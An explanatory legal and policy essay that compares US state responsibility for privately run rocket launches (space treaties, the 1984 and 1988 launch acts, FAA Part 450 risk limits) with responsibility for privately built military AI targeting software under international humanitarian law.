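# State safety obligations when private firms build military AI: what the privatisation of rocket launch shows

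## What a state still owes when private firms do its dangerous work

Private companies launch rockets from American soil under federal licence and build weapons and software that the United States armed forces use to find and attack targets. Both kinds of work can kill bystanders. When the United States let private firms take over launches from its own agencies, it had to decide who would check safety, who would pay injured outsiders and how much of the loss the government would cover. The same questions arise with suppliers of military artificial intelligence (AI). International law limits the answers, because a state that hires or permits a private firm keeps some duties of its own. Those duties are broader for rockets than for weapons software.

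In November 2026, a booster from Starship, a rocket that the American company SpaceX flies from south Texas, exploded over the Gulf of Mexico. Suspected debris washed up on Bagdad Beach in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas, and Mexican authorities urged SpaceX to take responsibility (Corpi, 2026, *Mexico says SpaceX must take responsibility as suspected rocket debris washes ashore*). Suppose a heavier piece had hit a Mexican town and killed a family. The US government was responsible for checking the launch beforehand through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private launches. It would also have owed Mexico compensation, however careful SpaceX had been, though SpaceX's insurers might have paid. Mexico could have claimed compensation from Washington through diplomats, or the family's relatives could have sued in an American court.

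In an invented wartime case, the US Army buys software that combines drone video, intercepted calls and older records to flag buildings as likely enemy command posts. It flags a house that an armed group left a year ago and where families now live. An officer with a few minutes to decide accepts the result, and an aircraft destroys the house. The army had to check the software because it was the one that wanted it. The United States must pay compensation if the strike broke the law of armed conflict, but an honest mistake after reasonable precautions may not have broken it. Survivors who sued the supplier in an American court would probably face the government contractor defence, which shields a manufacturer from suits over a design the government approved in reasonably precise terms.

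The dead in both cases are third parties, a term for people or states harmed by an activity in which they took no part. An indemnity is a promise by one party, here usually the government, to cover another's losses or liability. The indemnity in American launch law provides for the government to pay third-party claims above the operator's required insurance, up to a ceiling, according to *Space Flight Liability* (2023), by the law firm Perkins Coie. The army's software is a decision-support system, which analyses data or recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. An older example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on the radar transmitters it detects.

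### Preventing, answering and repairing

The two cases involve three duties that people often confuse. A state has to prevent harm, which in practice means some form of safety review. It has to answer for harm, which lawyers call responsibility. And it has to repair harm, usually with money. A state can do well on one duty and still owe another. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, recounts how French officers at firing practice in 1906 unintentionally killed an American aboard a passing American ship, and France still paid.

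A state can hand over much of the work of prevention, but it keeps its duty to supervise. After Starship's seventh test flight blew up over the Caribbean in 2025, SpaceX investigated and gave the FAA a report two weeks later, as federal rules require. Vogell and Philip (2026), in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, found that the company had relied partly on videos from cruise passengers and resort guests to count and track the falling pieces. The FAA heavily redacted the report before releasing it and withheld information about where debris fell. The regulator therefore depends on the operator for the facts, and outsiders may never see them.

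A state cannot hand over its responsibility to a contractor. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, worked with 17 governments, including those of Switzerland and the United States, on the *Montreux Document* (2009), a statement about private military companies. The governments accepted that states "retain their obligations under international law" when they contract work out, and that a state may not contract out tasks which the law of armed conflict explicitly assigns to its own agents. The document gives the command of a prisoner-of-war camp as an example, but does not list the choice of targets.

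A state can hand over only part of its duty to repair harm. Anyone can supply the money, and a government may require a firm or its insurer to pay first. But under international law the government still owes the debt to the injured state, and it cannot reject a valid claim because its contractor had too little insurance.

### The rules for rockets

Two treaties govern the Mexican case. The older is the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Under its Article VI, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a private launch needs a government's permission, and the government must keep supervising the activity after lift-off.

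Article VII makes a state internationally liable for damage caused by an object if the state launches it, procures its launch, or supplies the territory or facility for the launch. Several states can therefore be liable for one rocket. If a French company paid for a launch from Texas, the United States would be liable because its territory was used, whether or not France was also liable.

The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972), or Liability Convention, turns Article VII into a working scheme with two standards:

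- For damage on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight, a launching state is "absolutely liable". The claimant has to prove damage and its cause, and nobody's carelessness.
- For damage elsewhere to another state's space object, or to people and property aboard it, the launching state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible.

The split makes sense because a family in Tamaulipas never chose to be near a rocket and could hardly work out how a valve failed, whereas two satellite operators both accepted the risks of orbit.

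The debris on Bagdad Beach counts as a space object even if the booster never reached orbit, because "launching" includes an attempted launch and "space object" includes the launch vehicle and its parts. "Damage" means death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. A collapsed roof clearly qualifies, but a beach littered with metal is a harder case because Mexico would have to show what property was damaged and how. A claim would be harder still for the Moon, where a used Falcon 9 stage, also from SpaceX, left a crater about 18 metres across in August 2026. Agrawal (2026), in *A crater of our own making*, points out that states are responsible for such private activities under Article VI, but the impact does not by itself make a straightforward liability claim.

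Under absolute liability, a launching state can reduce or avoid payment only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. It loses this defence if its own activity violated international law.

The victims' state presents these claims for them through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and the victims need not go through the American courts first. If a year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a three-member commission, whose award is binding only if both states have agreed that it should be. States have very rarely brought such claims. The convention does not protect the launching state's own nationals. Homeowners in south Texas who blame Starship tests for cracked walls and shifting foundations have sued SpaceX in the United States, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Faces Major Lawsuit as Starship Tests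 Destroy Homes in Port Isabel* (2026). If the tests caused the same damage to homes in Mexico, the Mexican government could claim compensation from the United States.

### The rules for war

No treaty makes a state answer for its arms suppliers in this way, so the general law applies. The standard text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers. Under it, a state is responsible only if conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations.

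Private conduct is not normally attributed to the state. The International Law Commission traces this principle to the Tellini case of 1923, in which assassins killed members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil. The League of Nations consulted jurists, who concluded that a state bears responsibility in such a case only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to pursue the criminal. Greece would therefore have been responsible for its own failure to guard against the killing, rather than for the killing itself.

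Three of the commission's articles decide most questions about contractors. Article 4 covers state organs, such as an army or a ministry, and Article 7 keeps their conduct attributable to the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The officer and the aircrew belong to the armed forces, so the strike that ruined the house is an act of the United States, whoever wrote the code. The same would be true if the weapon were autonomous. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reaches that conclusion for military cyber commands. If the state's own organ fields the system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action.

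Individual responsibility is harder to establish. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which people and software share a decision so closely that no one person seems to have made it. The developer might blame the data, for example, while the officer blames what the screen showed. The state remains responsible even then, so *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats individual and state responsibility as separate questions.

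Article 5 can apply when the contractor's own staff do the work. It attributes to the state the conduct of a private body that the state's law has empowered to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", provided the body is acting in that capacity. The commission's commentary, *State responsibility*, gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Its policing counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales and purchases of rolling stock do not. Contractors who chose targets for an army would be much like the railway police, while engineers who kept the servers running would be more like the ticket sellers. The line is uncertain, though, because, as Maddocks (2019) notes in *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict*, international law has no agreed meaning of "governmental authority" and it is unclear what counts as empowerment by law.

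Article 8 attributes private persons' conduct to a state when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Funding them is not enough, nor is their dependence on the state. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute all the acts of the contra rebels to the United States, which funded them, because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Maddocks found that no court or tribunal up to 2019 had seen enough evidence to meet this test. She thinks a state might meet it by planning a contractor's operation, specifying the training and weapons, and supervising the work on the ground. A normal software contract involves far less control, so the supplier's decisions about training data, testing and updates will usually remain private conduct.

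The injured then have to look for something the state itself did wrong. The attack, for example, may have been unlawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out. A commander who trusted a system known to run on stale records may well have failed to take feasible precautions. Albader would not accept a software malfunction as an excuse. Force majeure, the defence of unforeseen or irresistible events, is unavailable to a state that helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a state that fields an autonomous weapon has usually done at least one of those.

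A state may also fail to oversee the firm properly. Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions obliges states to respect the conventions and to ensure respect for them. The Montreux Document interprets this to mean that a state that hires a private military company must, within its power, ensure that the company knows and trains for its obligations, take measures to prevent violations, and suppress those that occur. Its definition of such a company includes one that maintains or operates weapons systems. This fits a supplier whose engineers work alongside troops better than one that only delivers software. A state can also use its own weapons review, a legal check that a new weapon can be used within the law of armed conflict, to prevent violations.

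Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, requires a party that violates the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". It also makes that party responsible for all acts of "persons forming part of its armed forces" (ICRC, *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)*). That phrase covers soldiers but not a programmer at a supplier's office, and the programmer's employer has no matching duty at the international level. Human rights law, for example, currently places obligations on states but none on private AI developers, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

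### What binds the United States

Both space treaties bind the United States. The Outer Space Treaty could not enter into force without US ratification, and the United States ratified the Liability Convention in 1973.

The military rules are patchier. The commission's articles are not a treaty and are not binding in themselves, but according to Albader, the International Court of Justice has treated Articles 4 and 8 as customary law. Customary law binds even states that have signed nothing, with a limited exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming, as the Lieber Institute explains in *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*. Tribunals have also widely supported Article 5, though there are doubts about its exact scope. The United States is a party to the Geneva Conventions and so to their common Article 1. It signed Additional Protocol I but never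 ratified it, so the protocol's Article 91 does not bind it as treaty law. But it is also a party to the Hague Convention IV of 1907, whose Article 3 imposes nearly the same duties for war on land. The Montreux Document only restates existing obligations.

Space law therefore differs from the general law of state responsibility mainly in how it treats private conduct. Under space law, the United States is responsible for SpaceX's activities in space even if the government did not direct them, and it must pay for damage on foreign ground even if no one was at fault. Under general law, a state is responsible only if the firm's conduct is attributable to it or if it failed in a duty of its own. Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows for stricter special rules, which the space treaties provide, but military AI has no equivalent rules.

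A state is responsible for less when its firms sell military AI abroad than when they launch rockets for foreign customers. If a Texas company launches a foreign customer's satellite and the rocket falls on Mexico, the United States is liable. But when a foreign army uses a Texas company's targeting software and destroys the wrong house, the foreign state is responsible for what its soldiers did. The United States is responsible only for its own conduct, for instance if it knowingly assisted unlawful attacks, or if it failed to do what it could, as the company's home state, to keep the firm within the law of armed conflict.

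## How American rocket launches passed from government agencies to private firms

The space treaties set what the United States owes other countries when a rocket falls on them, but American law determines who pays at home. Until the 1980s the government paid nearly all of it, because it ordered the launches. In 1984 Congress made private operators responsible for their own launches and put no limit on what they might owe. The Air Force then added to the operators' obligations through its contracts. Congress did not agree to share the largest losses until November 1988.

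### When the government bought its launches

Martin Marietta, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics built the big American rockets, but the Air Force and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) decided what flew and when. The agencies also carried the risk. They typically bought no insurance for their launch pads and paid for any damage themselves, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002). The Air Force indemnified its contractors under Public Law 85-804, a statute on defence contracts, and NASA did so under its founding act. If a Titan rocket had crashed into a town, its manufacturer could have had the government pay for the damage.

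NASA also launched satellites for private customers, more than 200 times according to Gress (2003) in *2002 Commercial Space Transportation Lecture Series*. From the late 1970s, NASA made these customers buy liability insurance. It usually required $500 million in coverage for a single satellite on the Space Shuttle, its reusable crewed spacecraft, and $750 million when several customers shared a flight. NASA based the $500 million figure more on what the insurance market could provide than on any calculation of risk. Lloyd's of London had told NASA's general counsel that it could easily find that much, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Financial Responsibility for Reentry Vehicle Operations* (1995), and NASA thought it ample for flights that headed out over the ocean.

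Above that amount, NASA could indemnify the customers. They also signed cross-waivers, in which each participant agreed to bear its own losses and give up claims against the others, so nobody had to insure against wrecking another participant's satellite. Private rocket companies later expected the same treatment.

### The handover of 1984

In 1982 Deke Slayton, a former astronaut, launched a private rocket from Matagorda Island, off Texas, using a motor from a Minuteman missile. No single agency was in charge of private launches, so Slayton had to get approval from several, including the State Department, the Treasury, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FAA.

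Other companies wanted to keep flying the Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets, which the government was phasing out in favour of the Shuttle. In a May 1983 policy announcement, the White House (1983) welcomed the idea. Private firms would take over production costs, rent government facilities that might otherwise stand idle, and give the Shuttle a backup at almost no public expense. The government would regulate them only as far as public safety and its national and international obligations required, and would not subsidise them. But it would keep selling Shuttle flights to commercial customers at fixed prices until 1988. Gress remembers those prices as far below what a flight cost NASA, so the government would be undercutting the firms it was encouraging to enter the market.

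Gress, who managed launch licensing at the FAA until 2002, had heard that NASA was not interested in licensing private launches and that the Commerce Department badly wanted to do it. The industry was content with the Department of Transportation as long as the FAA, a part of that department with a reputation for rigour, was not involved. Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, agreed to that condition and set up the licensing office within the Office of the Secretary. The department moved the office to the FAA in the 1990s.

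In February 1984, Executive Order 12465 made the Department of Transportation the lead agency for "encouraging and facilitating" private launches (White House, 1984). It left every other agency's powers intact, so the Air Force kept control of its ranges, the coastal sites with the launch pads and tracking equipment that most private rockets would need.

Congress then passed the Commercial Space Launch Act in October. The act required operators to hold a licence and let the department decide how much liability insurance each must carry, taking account of the country's treaty obligations. Congress gave the department no formula for setting the amount. The required insurance did not limit what an operator might owe. A firm with $300 million of cover that caused $1 billion of damage would have had to find the other $700 million itself or go bankrupt. If the victims were Mexican, the United States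 would have owed Mexico the money under the Liability Convention, and could then have demanded a contribution from the operator.

The Act therefore allowed the Titan's manufacturer to receive a government indemnity when the Air Force bought a launch, but not when a satellite company bought one from the same pad.

### Challenger brings the customers back

The department published an interim licensing rule in 1986, and "then nothing", as Gress puts it. Private firms had few customers while Shuttle launches were cheap. Satellite owners who disliked the Shuttle's delays and strict safety tests for cargo could go to Arianespace, the European launch company.

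In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after lift-off and killed its seven crew. That summer President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 254, which took commercial and foreign satellites off the Shuttle. According to Gress, it made an exception for cargo that needed a crew to tend it. *Why Reagan Should Give a Green Light to Private Space Launchers*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted 43 commercial and foreign satellites awaiting launch.

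After the *Challenger* accident grounded the Shuttle, other American rockets were not ready to take over its payloads. A Titan 34D failed at Vandenberg Air Force Base in 1986, causing $58.1 million of damage and closing its launch pad for nine months. Atlas and Delta rockets also failed in this period. Arianespace took the largest share of the launch market while the Shuttle was grounded.

A presidential directive of February 1988 then required federal agencies to buy launches from commercial companies, according to the FAA's *Commercial Space Industry*. Reagan had approved the new space policy on 5 January but held it back until a review of commercial measures was ready, according to the White House's *Presidential Directive on National Space Policy* (1988). Under one of those measures, the government promised not to claim for damage to its launch sites above the insurance that the Department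 of Transportation required.

### The Air Force's terms

A company that wanted to launch from an Air Force range had to sign a contract with the Air Force, which issued a revised model agreement in January 1988. Under the agreement, the company accepted all liability to third parties arising from its use of the range, up to the most insurance it could buy. The only exception was for intentional misconduct by the government or its contractors, so the company would still pay if an Air Force technician had been careless. The company also had to indemnify the government, its contractors and their staff.

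Another clause preserved the United States' right to sue the user for damage to government property and for "liability incurred under U.S. or international law or agreement". The FAA concludes that operators were ultimately responsible for the worst loss a launch could cause, whether or not insurance was available. Martin Marietta's range agreement required it to buy the maximum liability cover on the market, according to the Commercial Space Report's *New Government Space Policy Opens Opportunities For Entrepreneurs* (1988).

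After decades of indemnifying the companies that launched its rockets, the Air Force now required the companies to indemnify it. There was a case for this, since the Air Force gained nothing directly from a private television satellite and had no obvious reason to risk public money on it. It later softened the terms, leaving any liability beyond the insurance to be settled under ordinary American law. Operators no longer had to make an open-ended promise, but they still received no indemnity of their own.

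### Betting the company

The House subcommittee on space held hearings in September 1987 on the obstacles facing the industry. In December its chairman, Bill Nelson of Florida, and 21 other members introduced H.R. 3765, which would have required operators to buy no more than $500 million of liability insurance, with the Department of Transportation covering damage above that. The subcommittee heard evidence on the bill in February 1988, and a Senate subcommittee took up the successor bills in May.

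Operators large and small testified that they had to "bet the company" on each launch or stay out of the business. The House committee noted that no launch accident anywhere had yet led to a successful third-party claim. But claims from a rare disaster could exceed any insurance the operators could buy, and estimates of the cover available ran from $300 million to $500 million per launch. Alexander & Alexander, an insurance broker, explained that cover was limited because insurers set prices by averaging over many similar events, and there were too few launches to average. Insurers had also just lost heavily on space business.

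Foreign competitors had lighter liability terms. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Arianespace required liability cover of only 400 million French francs, then about $63 million, and offered full indemnity above that. An American operator might have to buy eight times as much cover and still bear any excess itself.

Some witnesses and senators doubted that an indemnity would fix this. Joel Greenberg, who ran the consultancy Princeton Synergetics, testified that indemnity alone did not affect competitiveness, since it was one part of a larger package of state support. He expected American rockets to become uncompetitive in the long run and to need subsidies or another public rescue. Ernest Hollings, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had "serious reservations" about giving launch firms a protection that other American industries lacked.

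Part of the insurance industry objected to the $500 million ceiling. These insurers argued that operators would have no reason to buy more cover than the law required, even when more was available at a reasonable price, so the market would stop growing and taxpayers would have to cover the rest. Operators replied that a ceiling would ease demand on a small market and allow it to grow. The operators were right about growth. By 1995 the department's consultants found $500 million of cover readily available and heard talk of $1 billion. The insurers' point about taxpayers was sounder, because as the market grew, the ceiling left taxpayers exposed to losses that private insurers might have covered.

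### The administration's alternative

The Reagan administration opposed H.R. 3765 and wanted to cap non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering, at $200,000 per injured person, with no cap on economic losses such as lost wages. It also wanted operators to pay into a shared insurance pool instead of having a government indemnity.

Under the House bill, taxpayers would have helped pay for a disaster, whereas the administration would have shifted some of the cost to the victims. A retired woman killed by debris on a Florida beach, for example, would have had no wages to lose, so most of her family's claim might have been subject to the cap.

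The plan's pool and damage cap both had problems. A pool needs many members or many launches, and forecasters expected only 20 to 30 launches a year to be open to international competition, shared among very few operators. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also rejected a pool in June 1988 because it would have too few members. The damage cap required rewriting injury law, which Nelson said was outside the committee's jurisdiction and too controversial a way to solve an urgent problem.

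Even Commercial Space Report, a newsletter devoted to free enterprise in space, criticised the cap. It could accept a limit on the insurance a firm must carry, but not on the firm's liability to people it hurts. Large airlines, for instance, had to carry only $20 million of third-party cover plus $300,000 for each passenger seat, yet their liability was unlimited. The newsletter argued that a legal limit on liability would be "morally indefensible" and would make rockets look as uninsurable as nuclear reactors. This was the better argument, because a company can be helped with a ruinous loss without reducing what injured people can claim.

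### What Congress chose, and why

Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act Amendments in October 1988, and Reagan signed them on 15 November. They required licensed launch firms to insure, up to a ceiling, against the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss reasonably expected from a launch. They also required cross-waivers, in which the parties to a launch agree not to claim against each other for their own losses. The amendments provided for the government to pay a further layer of claims above the insurance, and victims kept their full right to damages.

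By then this was the easiest solution to defend. NASA had already used insurance, indemnity and cross-waivers on the Shuttle, and launch firms testified that they had entered the business expecting similar terms. The House committee chose $500 million because it was the most insurance the market could supply. The Senate committee cited the Shuttle figure and the cover airlines routinely bought, and admitted that nobody had a precise method for assessing the risk. Both committees wanted an industry that could compete with Arianespace. The U.S. Congress' *Commercial Space Launch Act Amendments of 1988* (1988) also includes a finding that federal policy should recognise the country's treaty responsibility for its citizens' activities in space. The United States would owe foreign victims compensation anyway, so it benefited from a law that made operators insure the government as well as themselves.

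The government got that protection at no cost to itself. To meet the administration's objections, Congress also set the indemnity to expire after five years instead of the ten first proposed, though it has since extended it several times. The order of events probably helped Congress, because operators already bore the whole risk under the 1984 Act and the Air Force's contracts and had to accept conditions in return for relief. Congress would have had less to trade if it had offered an indemnity at the outset.

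### Did liability hold the industry back?

According to the FAA, no launch licence had been issued by November 1988. Gress remembers one for a suborbital flight by Conatec from White Sands, New Mexico, but that rocket never flew. Either way, no licensed launch took place during the four years of unlimited liability. Slayton's company made the first in March 1989 with a suborbital rocket, and McDonnell Douglas put the first licensed payload into orbit that August.

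The March launch came only four months after the law changed, so much of the work of finding a customer, preparing the rocket and getting a licence had probably begun earlier. The timing therefore does not prove that the indemnity made private launches possible. Liability was also only one of several obstacles. The Heritage Foundation named the fear of competing with subsidised government launches as the main barrier to raising money. Hudgins (1988), in *Next Step for U.S. Space Policy*, credited reforms that began in August 1986 with removing that competition, but by then American rockets were failing and Arianespace had the customers.

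The operators' testimony is the best evidence that liability mattered. They had an interest in a government guarantee, but the broker's account of the thin insurance market supports them. Firms may also have kept investing before 1988 only because they expected Congress to give them the Shuttle's terms. Liability probably mattered little while the Shuttle was taking the customers, and more once companies had to sign the Air Force's agreement. It is impossible to tell how much more, because every licensed launch took place after Congress changed the terms.

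## Who checks that a private launch is safe

Between 1989 and late 2023 the FAA licensed about 676 launches and re-entries, nearly half of them in the last five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). Anyone who launches from the United States needs a licence, as does an American who launches from abroad. The FAA checks whether the flight would endanger third parties, not whether the rocket will work, and it relies heavily on the operator's own calculations. The armed forces handle ground safety at their own bases and need no licence for their own launches.

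### One application

A small company that wanted to launch a Brazilian weather satellite from Cape Canaveral in Florida would first have to talk to the FAA about the rocket, the timetable and how it plans to meet each rule. These talks can last from months to years. Once the FAA accepts a written application, the agency has 180 days to approve or refuse it, but can pause that period while waiting for missing information.

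The review has five parts:

- **Safety.** This is the largest part. The FAA examines the company's safety organisation, its methods and its estimate of the danger to the public.
- **Policy.** The FAA asks the Defense and State Departments, among others, whether the launch would cause trouble for national security, foreign policy or the country's treaty obligations.
- **Payload.** The FAA and the same departments consider the satellite itself. They would skip this step if the US government owned the satellite, or if the Federal Communications Commission or the Commerce Department already regulated it.
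- **Financial responsibility.** The FAA works out the maximum probable loss that the company must insure against.
- **Environment.** The company may have to prepare an environmental assessment, or pay for a full impact statement.

The company also needs a written agreement with the FAA's air traffic arm about which airspace to close and for how long.

These checks don't cover whether the Brazilian owner's satellite will reach orbit. Engineers call that mission assurance, and the FAA leaves it to the company and its customer. If a rocket falls into an empty stretch of the Atlantic, the customer loses the satellite, but the company may not have broken any safety rule. The FAA wants the public risk from launches to be a small fraction of the risks people already live with, such as the risk that cars pose to pedestrians, but it doesn't try to remove all danger.

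### How much danger the rules allow

The current rules, Part 450, set numerical limits for that aim in section 450.101. The limits below come from *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations.

| Who or what is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, outside aircraft | 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties (1 in 10,000) |
| Any one member of the public | 1 × 10⁻⁶ chance of becoming a casualty (1 in a million) |
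| Staff of other operations at or near the site, as a group | 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties |
| Any one of those staff | 1 × 10⁻⁵ chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 × 10⁻⁶ chance of a hit by dangerous debris |
| Assets that a federal agency has named as critical | 1 × 10⁻³ chance of losing their function, or 1 × 10⁻⁴ for a critical payload |

Expected casualties are the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if the company could repeat it many times. To calculate this, the company lists the ways the rocket could fail, multiplies the probability of each by the average number of casualties that the debris, toxic gas or blast would cause, and adds up the results.

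Suppose the rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of veering off course. If it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that debris reaches a coastal town, where it would hurt three people on average. The expected casualties are

0.02 × 0.001 × 3 = 0.00006

which is below the limit of 0.0001. If the route also crossed an island that added another 0.00005, the total would come to 0.00011 and the company could not fly. It would have to change the route or build a more reliable rocket.

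The limit for individuals covers serious dangers to one person that barely change the total risk. A man fishing from a pier near the launch pad might face a 1 in 200,000 chance of death or serious injury. That adds only 0.000005 to the total, but it is five times the limit for one person, so the company would have to clear the pier.

A third test covers disasters, because a very reliable rocket could meet both limits even if a failure would kill hundreds of people. The company has to assume that a failure has happened and calculate how many people it would hurt on average, a figure called conditional expected casualties. In the example this is 0.001 × 3, or 0.003. Above 0.001, the company must either be able to end the flight early or convince the FAA that the rocket has proved reliable enough. At 0.003 it could use an abort system built to the ordinary standard, but above 0.01 the system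 would have to meet a stricter one.

All these limits apply to each launch separately, so the total danger to the public grows with the number of launches. American companies made 154 commercial launches in 2024. If every one had been exactly at the collective limit, the expected number of casualties for the year would have been about 0.015, or one every 65 years at that rate. With ten times as many launches, it would be one every six or seven years, and every launch would still comply. Section 450.101 sets no annual limit. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety has recommended one in addition to per-launch limits, set at a third of the risk that conventional aviation poses to people on the ground.

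### Ending a flight early

Flight abort means deliberately ending a flight, usually by shutting down the engines or destroying the rocket. Before launch, the operator sets limits around the planned path. The abort system must act if reliable data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, or if the operator loses track of a rocket that might still cross one. The limits must allow for the delay between the crossing and the abort. They must also avoid aborts that would increase the danger, because a rocket that breaks up above a city may hurt more people than one that flies on for another ten seconds.

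Part 450 mostly sets the results operators must reach and lets them choose the method. The older rules for single-use rockets prescribed detailed methods, many of which went out of date as rockets changed. Those for reusable rockets were so general that companies could not tell what the FAA wanted. An operator can now follow a government or industry standard, or devise its own method and ask the FAA to accept it. The FAA also publishes guidance, such as *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), which describes acceptable methods without making them compulsory.

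This suits companies with new kinds of rocket, but it makes the regulator's job harder. A regulator needs little expertise to check that a bolt has the prescribed thickness but, as the consultant Caryn Schenewerk told a Senate committee in 2023, needs a lot to judge whether an unfamiliar statistical model gives the right answer.

### After the licence

One licence can cover many launches of the same family of rockets, from several sites, so much of the supervision happens after the licence is issued. Each operator must appoint a safety official who can examine every part of the operation and has direct access to the mission director, who gives final approval to proceed. The mission director must address all of that official's concerns. After each flight, the operator compares the data with its earlier assumptions and must resolve anything that affects public safety before the rocket flies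 again.

Operators also investigate their own accidents, as SpaceX did after its seventh Starship flight. The FAA can inspect sites and open its own investigation. It can suspend or revoke a licence if the operator has not substantially complied with the rules, or if public safety requires it. It can also suspend a licence if a launch has killed or seriously injured someone and more flights would probably do the same, but only for "as brief a period as possible".

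The FAA's main leverage over a launch company is its power to delay the next flight. It can also fine the company up to $100,000 for each violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. In 2024 the FAA proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX for allegedly failing to follow its licence on two launches in 2023. SpaceX launched 134 Falcon rockets in 2024, about one every three days, so even a short grounding would probably cost it more than those penalties.

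### Sharing a base with the armed forces

The Air Force has much less say over private launches from its ranges than it had in 1988. Under the FAA's 2021 *Memorandum of Agreement* with the Department of the Air Force, the FAA runs the only approval process for licensed launches from Cape Canaveral and from Vandenberg in California, and the military accepts its decisions. Both are now bases of the Space Force, which is part of that department.

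The military remains in charge of safety on the ground. It decides where companies may put explosives, controls public access and assesses the risk to critical assets on the base. The FAA generally waives its ground safety rules at bases that meet its criteria. For the Brazilian satellite, the Space Force would decide where the company could safely keep its explosives, and the FAA would decide whether the rocket could fly.

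Congress pushed the two sides towards this arrangement with a 2018 law that bars the military from duplicating the FAA's requirements. The military can still add a flight-safety rule if the national security space programme would otherwise suffer, but it must notify the Department of Transportation first. The military can also raise security concerns while the FAA considers an application. The agreement lasts ten years, and either side can leave on 60 days' notice.

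### When the government launches for itself

Under section 50919(g) of title 51 of the US Code, the licensing law does not apply to a launch that "the Government carries out for the Government". Ground Based Space Matters' *Unlicensed Government Launches* (2016), a space-law blog post, interprets this to require that the government be the launch operator and that the launch be for the government. Having a government astronaut on board is not enough to make a launch a government launch, according to FindLaw's *Relationship to other executive agencies, laws, and international obligations*.

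The exemption makes some sense, because the agency in charge of a government launch already has authority over its safety, and a licence would mean one department asking another for permission. But the exemption also lets the agency that wants the launch decide whether it is safe enough.

The exemption was easier to apply when the Air Force ran its own launches. It now buys rides on private rockets. *National Security Space Launch* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes two ways of buying them under the current programme, Phase 3. Lane 2 is for the most critical satellites, and its three companies must be able to meet every military requirement. Lane 1 is open to newer companies and takes lighter payloads to easier orbits. Seven companies had qualified for it by July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force adds two startups to small medium launch pool* (2026). Lane 1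 cargo includes satellites that relay military data and track missiles. The Space Force is buying these in large numbers, so losing a few would do less harm.

Space Systems Command, which buys launches for the Space Force, sorts Lane 1 missions into four tiers, numbered 0 to 3. It treats Tier 0 much like a commercial launch. With each higher tier, it accepts less risk of failure and oversees the work more closely.

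That extra oversight is mission assurance. Oxford (2024) describes it as the government and the company sharing methods, tools and results to give the launch the best chance of success. Government engineers therefore give a Tier 3 mission more attention than a Tier 0 mission, mainly to protect the satellite. People on the ground may also benefit from a more reliable rocket, but their safety is not the reason for the tiers, and a higher tier does not mean a stricter limit on expected casualties.

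The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses Tier 0 launches, although the command calls this "certification". Tiers 1 to 3 are less clear, because the command describes more government oversight but doesn't mention a licence. Whether a company needs one depends on who carries out the launch, which the tier does not determine. If a company flies its own rocket and the Space Force only buys the launch service and checks the engineering, section 50919 suggests that the company still needs a licence. The company does not need one if the Space Force carries out the launch itself.

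### Promoter and regulator

Congress told the Department of Transportation to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches and also to protect the public from them. The worry is that an agency with both duties will favour promotion over safety. In November 2026 the department announced a set of rule changes under the headline "Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space". It promised in the same announcement that safety standards would not suffer. The boastful headline shows the department's enthusiasm for private launches, but it isn't evidence that safety standards have suffered.

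Even if standards had slipped, it would be hard to tell from the accident record. If all 676 launches and re-entries up to 2023 had been at today's collective limit, the expected number of casualties would have been about 0.07 in total. If each had been ten times as dangerous as the limit allows, the expected total would still be below one, and there would have been at least an even chance that no bystander was harmed. So the FAA has to find errors in an operator's estimate by checking the calculation, because it cannot wait for accidents to reveal them.

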